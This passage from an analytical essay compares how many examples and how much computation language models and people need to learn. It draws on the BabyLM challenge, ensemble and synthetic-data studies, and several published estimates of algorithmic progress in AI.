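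Larger models therefore need somewhat fewer examples, but the measured reductions are far smaller than the factor of 3,100 to 15,500 between the number of examples Kimi K2 learned from and the number a person does. The models in these experiments were tens of thousands of times smaller than a brain, so the pattern might not hold at larger sizes. Still, the results suggest that increasing size alone, with present training methods, would not close the gap.

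A network may also need to be large only while it is learning. Kim and colleagues got their best results by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, which is another way of using more parameters. As the number and size of the models grew, the loss approached a level that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match. They then trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight such models. It kept 83% of the improvement from averaging, and did better than their formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size trained directly on the text. If a brain-sized network turns out to learn from fewer examples, a much smaller one might still be able to use most of what the larger one learned.

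## Examples needed to learn a skill

Children learn a language from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child hears 2 million to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. At two tokens per word, Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens come to about 7.8 trillion words, or 78,000 times that 100 million.

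Other estimates of the gap differ mainly in which models they consider. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three to four orders of magnitude, which implies a model that reads between 100 billion and a trillion words. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts it close to a factor of a million, comparing about 200 million tokens for a person reaching adulthood with tens to hundreds of trillions for the largest models. The gap has grown because developers keep adding training text, so its growth doesn't mean newer models learn less from each page. Newer models also know far more than older ones, so these comparisons don't hold performance fixed.

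### Words, bits, seconds and attempts

The size of the gap depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The table compares Kimi K2 with a 13-year-old in every row except the last. That row covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a program rewards its successes.

| Unit | Person | Machine | Machine ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1e8 | 7.8e12 | 78,000 |
| Seconds of life, against tokens | 4.1e8 | 1.55e13 | 38,000 |
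| Bits of input, by Cannell's estimates | 4e14 | 4e13 | 1/10 |
| Attempts at one practice problem | 1 or 2 | hundreds to thousands | 50 to a few thousand |

By Cannell's count of sensory bits, the child has received ten times as much data as the model. But much of that input is redundant, because what a person sees changes little from one moment to the next. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay counts sensory input in tokens instead, and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. Kimi K2 was trained on roughly 30 to 1,500 times as many.

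People who are blind or deaf provide some evidence on whether sensory input should count. The same essay says that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* is more cautious, saying that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. If the volume of sensory data explained human learning, losing most of it should do more damage than this.

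Children can also choose what to learn, by exploring and asking questions, whereas a language model in training reads whatever its developers supply. In theory, a learner that always picked the most informative example could need exponentially fewer examples. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that this probably doesn't explain much, because what children choose doesn't seem especially informative.

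The amount of practice a person needs to learn a skill also depends on where the count starts. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent about 93,000 waking hours since birth learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Including those hours makes the human figure nearly 5,000 times larger. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Waymo and Tesla have still needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data than this larger figure to train their self-driving systems.

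### The BabyLM challenge

A fairer test gives a model about as many words as a child hears and measures how well it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition called the BabyLM challenge. In its Strict track, models can learn from at most 100 million words. In the Strict-Small track, the limit is 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a collection of text, which in the first year was 56% transcribed or scripted speech.

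The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct one. GLUE, a set of tasks, tests understanding, for example by asking whether one sentence follows from another. Models get some further training on each GLUE task before the test. Other tests cover everyday knowledge and whether a model can keep track of which objects are in which box. In 2025 the organisers added measures of how closely models resemble people, such as whether the words that are difficult for a model also slow human readers down.

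The first year's winners did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words, including Meta's Llama 2. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and fill in missing words. For the 2025 challenge, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues retrained GPT-BERT and an older design, GPT-2, as baselines for new entries to beat (*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The table gives average scores on the language tasks, using the best version of GPT-BERT in each track.

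| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning 2025 entry for language tasks | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. On these tasks, a better design and training method more than made up for having a tenth of the data, although the organisers deliberately kept GPT-2's training simple. No 2025 entry in the Strict track beat GPT-BERT's score of 63.0. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same word limits for the 2026 challenge and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

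The remaining gap depends on the test. On BLiMP, some 2025 entries were comparable to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but on GLUE every entry scored below both that model and people. Charpentier and colleagues also highlight a paper on conversational norms, such as giving relevant answers, which found that models trained on 100 million words fall well short of children. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed a selection of these and similar models and concluded that they generally do not reach human level on grammar tests.

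Some of the rules favour the models. A child hears each sentence once, but a model can train on the same text repeatedly. The first two challenges set no limit on the number of passes, and the organisers argued that people also revisit their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify treating repeated training as equivalent to revisiting memories. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, so a model in the Strict track can still process a billion words.

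The training text may also be unlike what a child hears. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 19% of the 2024 winner's text was transcribed speech. A third of the text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model that had learned from far more than 100 million words. But unlike a child, the models in the text-only tracks have no sights or sounds to connect words to. Adding images has not helped so far. In 2024, no entry in the track for text and images beat the organisers' own models.

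### Evolution as earlier training

A child and a model that receive the same number of words may still have different starting points. A network normally begins with random weights, whereas a child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Some people therefore regard evolution as the brain's main training run and a human lifetime as fine-tuning, the short additional training given to a trained model to adapt it to a task. On this view, the factor of 78,000 compares the child's fine-tuning with the model's entire training.

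The usual reply is that the genome is too small to pass on much learned content. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds 0.75 gigabytes. (The Dwarkesh Podcast essay says 3 gigabytes, which assumes a full byte per base pair.) Kimi K2's weights take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 2,800 times as much as the genome. The brain's synapses hold an estimated 24 to 590 terabytes, or 32,000 to 780,000 times as much as the genome. So the genome cannot specify the strength of each synapse, and most of those values must come from growth and experience. The essay suggests that evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which measure the error that learning tries to reduce.

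This reply rules out a brain that is fully trained at birth, but the genome could still provide a useful head start. In principle, 0.75 gigabytes could hold a network of 375 million parameters at 16 bits each, which is larger than some of the models in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The space available is much smaller in practice, because only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins and only part of it concerns the brain. But even a short rule can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. For example, a convolutional network shares one edge detector across a whole picture, which takes only a few lines of code.

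Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, keys and enemies by sight. When they hid the main visual clues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and their exploration became almost random. A learning program that had never used such clues was largely unaffected by most of the changes. Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at this game. The experiment can't show how much of that knowledge was innate, because the players had also spent decades seeing ladders and keys.

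If evolution did most of the training, a developer has to supply the equivalent somehow, which is the idea behind Cotra's evolution anchor. The fair comparison would then be between a person and an already trained model, each learning something new. If the genome instead mainly supplies a good way of learning, the gap in words comes from a real difference in learning methods, and a developer who found a similar method might close most of it at once.

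The gap still remains when the comparison is between new skills. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. AI companies, by contrast, hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes for models that have already been trained on most of the internet. Evolution can't easily explain that difference, because the model has also had a long training before it starts on the new skill.

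### Spending computation to save data

Developers have had little reason to use data sparingly, because text has been plentiful and computation expensive. But according to Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text now grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for training grows fourfold each year. A developer can use the extra computation to train on the same text more times, train a larger model, train several models and combine them, or generate new text from existing text.

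Repetition is the simplest of these. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a text are almost as useful as the same amount of new text. Their formula implies that further passes always help a little, but Kim and colleagues found that with the usual settings, further passes eventually make the model worse. With their stronger penalty on large weights, the best single models were trained for 8 to 16 passes.

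Kim and colleagues saved more data by combining models into an ensemble than by making one model larger. Each model in an ensemble was trained on the same 200 million tokens, but with different random starting weights and the text in a different order. Kim and colleagues think combining the models helps because each one learns different features of the text. The table shows how much more data the standard method would need to match each result.

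| Method, using 200 million tokens | Equivalent data under the standard method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09× | Trained |
| One model of unlimited size | 2.29× | Extrapolated |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75× | Trained |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17× | Extrapolated |

The ensemble reduces the data needed by a factor of 3.75 but uses more training compute, so it improves sample efficiency and worsens training compute efficiency. If each of the five models makes 16 passes over the data, as the paper's rule of thumb suggests for this size, training them takes about 1.3e20 FLOP by the rule of six. Training one such model on a single pass over 750 million fresh tokens would take 6.3e18 FLOP, about a twentieth as much. The true difference is smaller because the standard method also repeats its data.

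Kim and colleagues also tried these methods on an already trained model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the whole collection. They describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Part of the improvement came from better settings. Updating the weights after smaller batches raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model trained on the full collection used the original settings and might also have improved with better ones.

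Synthetic text can also reduce the amount of real text a model needs. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues trained a model to write one document from another on a related subject, then used it to produce more training text from the same collection. Training with the added text achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. The method needs extra computation to match the documents, train the model that generates the text, and run it.

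Some methods reduce the data needed for learning without requiring more computation. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models trained to predict patterns on a grid, each produced by a hidden rule, before any training on language. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the models learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as without this training. The patterns contain no facts about the world, so the benefit seems to come from practice at working out a rule from examples. This supports the idea that a small amount of general preparation, such as evolution may have given the brain, can make later learning faster.

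The BabyLM challenge gives mixed evidence on how far computation can replace data. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong correlation between the computation an entry used and its score. In 2025, after the organisers limited the number of passes over the training data, Charpentier and colleagues found a positive correlation only in a new track where models learn by interacting with a larger one. But *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules still do not limit FLOP, so entrants can spend more computation on each pass.

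These savings are small compared with the difference in how many words a model and a child learn from. Even if the 17.5-fold improvement applied to all of Kimi K2's training, the model would still need more than 4,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. Developers also cannot simply multiply the savings from different methods, because several of them probably extract the same extra information from the text.

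### Learning within a prompt

Large language models can also learn from the text in their prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given a single example of an unfamiliar notation, or the instructions for a new piece of software, a model can often use it correctly straight away. In-context learning may need as few examples as human learning does, but the model keeps what it has learned only while the example or instructions remain in its prompt.

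The ability also depends on a lot of earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing the extra training in the GLUE tasks with zero-shot prompting, in which the model is given a task without worked examples. They concluded that BabyLM models had seen too little data for robust in-context learning. They cite a finding that the internal components that in-context learning relies on develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child can pick up the rules of a new game from one demonstration long before hearing 100 million words.

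Because of this, a model's sample efficiency in training can differ enormously from its sample efficiency on a new task afterwards. The ARC-AGI-3 test concerns the second. It puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment, where the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a program that succeeds only by trying everything gets little credit.

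When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. This is the fair figure to compare with other models' results. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its prompt. The model was the same in both cases, so its efficiency at learning within a prompt depended heavily on how the software handled its memory.

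If a score near 100% means that Astra needs about as few actions as a person, the gap in examples has almost closed for this kind of task. Astra may still be an inefficient learner in other respects, because the score leaves out the computation it uses for each action and the text it was trained on. Everything relevant to these environments also fits in a prompt, unlike what a person learns over months in a job.

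### Can the gap be explained away?

Some people argue that most of the apparent gap disappears once the comparison is fair. Humans bring years of experience to a new task, and evolution prepared them for it. Their brains are also far larger than most of the networks in these comparisons, partly because a system such as a self-driving one has to fit on a computer in the car. Developers have also barely tried to save data. On this view, existing methods such as larger models, synthetic data and practice inside a learned simulation of the world would close most of the remaining gap, though they would require more computation.

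Critics reply that nobody can yet build a program that learns to drive as quickly as a teenager, even if it first gets comparable general experience. If a general-purpose program could explore varied environments for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours, companies would presumably have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Defenders of the first view answer that such a program might need a computer too large for a car. This is possible but untested, since nobody has trained one.

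Model size is also only a small part of the explanation. Using the constants of the original Chinchilla law, the Dwarkesh Podcast essay calculates that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. The newer constants used above give an 18-fold reduction, which is still far too small.

Simulated practice, like that of EfficientZero, reduces the number of real examples needed rather than the computation. A program that masters a game after 100 real matches and 40 million simulated ones still has to process all 40 million, far more than a person would, even counting matches replayed in their head. Most of the gap between the program and a person would therefore remain in a forecast measured in FLOP.

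### Does the gap need to close?

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo questions whether machines need to learn from as few examples as people do. He compares the brain with a bird. Birds use much less energy to fly than planes do, and a bird as wasteful as a plane would soon die, yet planes work well. Similarly, natural selection favored brains that learn quickly, because an animal with a childhood ten times as long would have many more chances to be eaten before it could reproduce. Developers can collect more data without that risk, so the brain's efficiency is weak evidence about what a useful machine requires.

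Kokotajlo accepts that data efficiency could still be a serious obstacle, but he thinks anyone who says so has to show that transformative AI needs it and that developers will not achieve it soon after they can train models as large as the brain. He then makes the best case he can for both claims. Transformative work, such as managing companies, leading armies and designing chips, offers few examples to learn from. A slow learner would make many damaging mistakes, and the world might have changed by the time it had enough experience. Networks become more data-efficient as they grow, but too slowly to match people after a few more orders of magnitude of growth. A computer search for a better learning method might take as many generations as evolution did.

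He calls this a good argument but does not accept it. He had not checked its factual claims and suspected some were false. He also thinks that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that flight would have to wait for better energy efficiency or better control. The better efficiency turned out to be unnecessary, and control was easier than it looked. He acknowledges that a single historical case is weak evidence.

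For common tasks, the evidence since then favours Kokotajlo. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay emphasises the gap but agrees that inefficient learning can still be profitable, because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations. A developer can train a model on every public code repository and spread the cost over all its users, whereas no employer could afford to have one human programmer study them all.

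The argument is less convincing for tasks that are rare or slow. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person. If people learn call-centre work in a month, the machine needs 1,000 months of calls, which a centre with 1,000 desks produces in one month. If people need ten years to learn to run a large company, the machine needs 10,000 years. Ten thousand copies could gather that much experience in a year, but 10,000 companies would have to let an inexperienced machine run them.

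## Operations needed to learn, and algorithmic progress

A learner has to process every example it receives, so a machine that needs more experience usually needs more computation too. Training compute efficiency counts the total. For a machine and a person it is the ratio

R(L) = C_machine(L) / C_person(L)

where C(L) is the number of operations a learner performs on the way to a level of performance L. A ratio of 100 means that the machine needs 100 times as many operations as a person to become equally good.

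### A lifetime and a training run

A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 1e24 FLOP by the age of 32. With Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the total could be from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. One comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Another comment puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 2e26 FLOP. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) took 1e25 FLOP as the budget of a leading model at that time.

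| Training run | FLOP | Ratio to a lifetime of 1e24 | Ratio if a lifetime is 1e22 | Ratio if a lifetime is 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0e24 | 3 | 300 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.8e24 | 3.8 | 380 | 0.038 |
| Leading model, early 2024 | 1e25 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2e26 | 200 | 20,000 | 2 |

None of these ratios is R(L), because the models and the person end up with different abilities. The ratios also depend on developers' budgets. A measure of inefficiency should fall as learning methods improve, but these ratios keep rising because the compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year.

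A training run also serves far more people than an education does. Educating a million programmers takes a million lifetimes of computation, or 1e30 FLOP, while a developer can train one model and copy it. Spread over a million copies, GPT-4.5's training comes to 2e20 FLOP each, 5,000 times less than one human lifetime of computation. The per-copy figure helps in judging whether the training is worth its price, but not in judging how efficiently the model learns.

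Having many users also gives developers a reason to overtrain their models, which makes them cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that leading models are up to 100 times overtrained. If this means 100 times as many tokens per parameter as would minimize training compute, the original constants of the Chinchilla law imply about five times as much training compute for the same loss. So a ratio of 200 could include a factor of up to five that comes from the developer's choice to overtrain.

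### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can compare old and new machines at a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs 1e20 FLOP to reach a score that once took 1e21, its compute-equivalent gain is ten. A training run's effective compute is its physical FLOP multiplied by the gain since some base year.

The best-known early measurement of algorithmic progress is for image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* recounts that Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 popular models and compared them with AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra drew on this result for her forecast.

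Measured progress depends on the target performance and the task. Progress looks small when an early model can reach the target with a little more compute. A harder target can make it look enormous, because the early model might not reach it at any realistic budget. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, or about four times less per year. A later statistical study of image recognition, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses, estimated the rate of progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5.

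For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 231 models released from 2012 onwards and looked at how well each predicted standard passages of text. They started from the Chinchilla law and replaced the numbers of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, with effective quantities that grow every year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years), D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

The constants a and b are the annual rates of improvement in the use of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to the rate for compute. In the preferred version of the model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The common figure of about 3× a year comes from this estimate.

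If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues were cautious about this number because nothing in their data shows a gain that large. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with 22,000 times the usual compute, so there is no old model to compare with the new ones.

### Why current estimates disagree

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that

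capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k describes how much capability increases with compute, and b describes the quality of a model's methods and data. k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same yearly gain through compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

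Dividing by k makes the estimate sensitive to the value of k. The rate is 4× a year with the value from Llama 2 (0.20) and 20× a year with the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12). A lower k gives a higher rate because it means that compute accounts for less of the improvement and better methods for more. The full range, allowing for statistical error, is 1× to 50× a year.

MIRI's post estimates how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a combined index of ten tests. For each of a series of scores on the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line and almost 60× a year on a weighted average of the lines.

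| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined test scores | about 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

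The last range is the MIRI author's own 80% interval for the following year, around a best guess of 20×.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure covers only the main training run, while the two later ones include some gains from post-training, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers. MIRI also counts models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation, while Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded them. Distillation can help a developer catch up with the best existing model but not surpass it, so the rate of catching up probably overstates progress at the frontier.

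MIRI's individual trend lines range from 2× to 30,000× a year, and some rest on only two or three models. One critic in the comments thought that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. The author removed both and still got a median of 16× and an average of 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. They then compared predictions for one score. The critic expected the least compute needed to reach it to fall about 13-fold in a year, which the author also thought quite likely. The critic still believed that such numbers exaggerate real progress, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests.

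The 3× estimate could also be too high, because its model assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Anson Ho, who was lead author on both papers, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting for this could reduce the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess, with post-training included, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

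Some of the apparent agreement between estimates is also misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 3× figure alongside a guess of 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the 3× from *The Price of Progress*. But the last figure is the fall in the cost of using a model. Training and run-time efficiency can improve at different rates, so a match between them doesn't confirm either.

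### Gains that appear only at large scale

None of these estimates shows which inventions produced the gains, or whether a small training run benefits as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild the 22,000× from its parts. (Hans Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*.)

The first experiments were ablations, which undo one improvement and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

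| Improvement | Gain in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW) instead of plain SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Choice of schedule for shrinking the training steps | under 1.05× |

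Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that undoes the changes to rescaling, word order, activation function and schedule together. The product of the separate gains implied that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as a modern transformer, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They made a similar comparison with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and was a standard design for language before transformers. The product of the separate gains was 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

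They explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one part from a modern system therefore makes that part look more important than it was when engineers introduced it. The exact size of the overlap is uncertain. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the modern transformer's advantage was 2.7× over the Retro Transformer and 5.9× over the LSTM.

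Even with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100× at this small scale. They therefore trained the three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the loss to

Loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove.

| Design | A | α |
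|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so its loss falls more slowly as compute grows and its disadvantage widens.

The other improvement that depends on scale is a better division of compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute that the newer rule saves. The factor is only 1.2 at 1e20 FLOP, where a test of both rules would have shown little difference, but it rises to 3.7 at 1.3e22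 and about 130 at 1e26.

At 1.3e22 FLOP, taken as a typical budget for 2023, the gains since the LSTM multiply to about 3,360×. The transformer accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7×, and everything else, including mixtures of experts, for 2.6×. The gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 1e16 FLOP the total might be only 20×, which is less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years.

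The 3,360× figure is an extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 1e17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to almost 36,000×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. The evidence that the slopes differ seems stronger than the evidence for how much they differ, since an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers scale better.

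If most gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget, without making any algorithmic improvements. The model's efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary dense transformer.

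This complicates forecasts that multiply growth in compute by algorithmic progress as if the two were independent. If budgets stopped growing, part of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too. But scale can't be the whole explanation. Anson Ho points out that in the year before he wrote, models improved with little growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

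### One multiplier or many

The same mathematics applies to a brain and a machine. Suppose that a brain-like learner's removable error falls as a × C^(−α) and the machine's falls as b × C^(−β). When both have the same error,

C_machine / C_brain = (b/a)^(1/β) × C_brain^(α/β − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the ratio is the same at every level of performance. Otherwise the ratio changes with scale, and the fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM show how quickly.

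| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1e16 | 1.5e17 | 15 |
| 1e20 | 5.4e22 | 540 |
| 1e26 | 1.2e31 | 120,000 |

Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments. The exact ratios in the other rows mean little, but their direction follows from the slopes.

Nobody has measured such a curve for a brain. Suppose that the brain-like learner has the transformer's exponent, the machine has the LSTM's, and each needs 1e20 FLOP to reach some modest level. The right multiplier at that level is 1. To match what the brain-like learner achieves with 1e26 FLOP, the machine needs 2.1e28, so the right multiplier there is about 210. If the exponents are swapped, the machine needs only 1/48 of the brain-like learner's 1e26 FLOP.

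A forecast needs the ratio only at the level of a transformative model, so a single number could still be correct. That number is hard to find because the available comparisons are at lower levels or in narrower tasks. If a small network needed ten times as much computation as an insect to learn the same behaviour, there would be little reason to use the same ratio when comparing a transformative model with a person.

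### Better data counted as better algorithms

Anson Ho gives a reason to doubt that better algorithms explain most of the measured gains. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are fairly similar.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Forecasters usually attribute any improvement in models that compute can't explain to algorithms, but this remainder includes the gains from everything developers have done to improve their training text. Early models learned from raw web pages, while later ones learn from text that developers have filtered, rewritten or generated to suit the tasks they care about.

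The methods described above can't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. If filtering removes half of a training text without making the model worse, the model reaches the same loss with half the tokens and about half the compute. A better learning rule that lets the model learn as much from half of the original text gives the same saving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate covers both effects.

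Distillation inflates the gain further, because researchers usually count only the smaller model's training. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain of more than 30× excludes the compute needed to train BERT first.

Patel and Han tried to measure the effects of training recipes and training text separately. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 1e19 FLOP, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0× over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7×.

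They conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because the sum of a text effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in test scores do not necessarily multiply when measured in compute. The separate gains multiply to 44×, while the combined gain they report, 1.57× a year, comes to only 15× over six years. Combined gains also fell well short of the product of the separate gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

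The share that comes from data may also be smaller in large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to repeat many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. However, the researchers who made that comparison claimed a 10× gain for their own new collection.

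Any such split also depends on the test. Researchers can't fairly use training loss to compare collections of text, since some text is easier to predict. They have to use tests of ability, and each test favours some kinds of text. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a collection from 2020, did worse than OpenWebText, from 2019. The Pile includes research papers, computer code and legal opinions, which probably help little with general multiple-choice questions. It might well have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

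The distinction matters for comparisons with brains because a fall in required compute does not always mean that the machine has become a better learner. Better text lowers R(L) even if the machine learns no more than before from a given page, and the gain might not carry over to skills for which there is little text to filter. A ratio based on training compute therefore reflects both the learner and its data.

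Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new forms of attention, a new parameter-update rule called Muon, and reinforcement learning that works on language models. Reinforcement learning still depends partly on data, because it can reward only successful attempts. It became practical once training on better text had produced models that succeeded often enough to learn this way.

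## Which measure the multiplier should track

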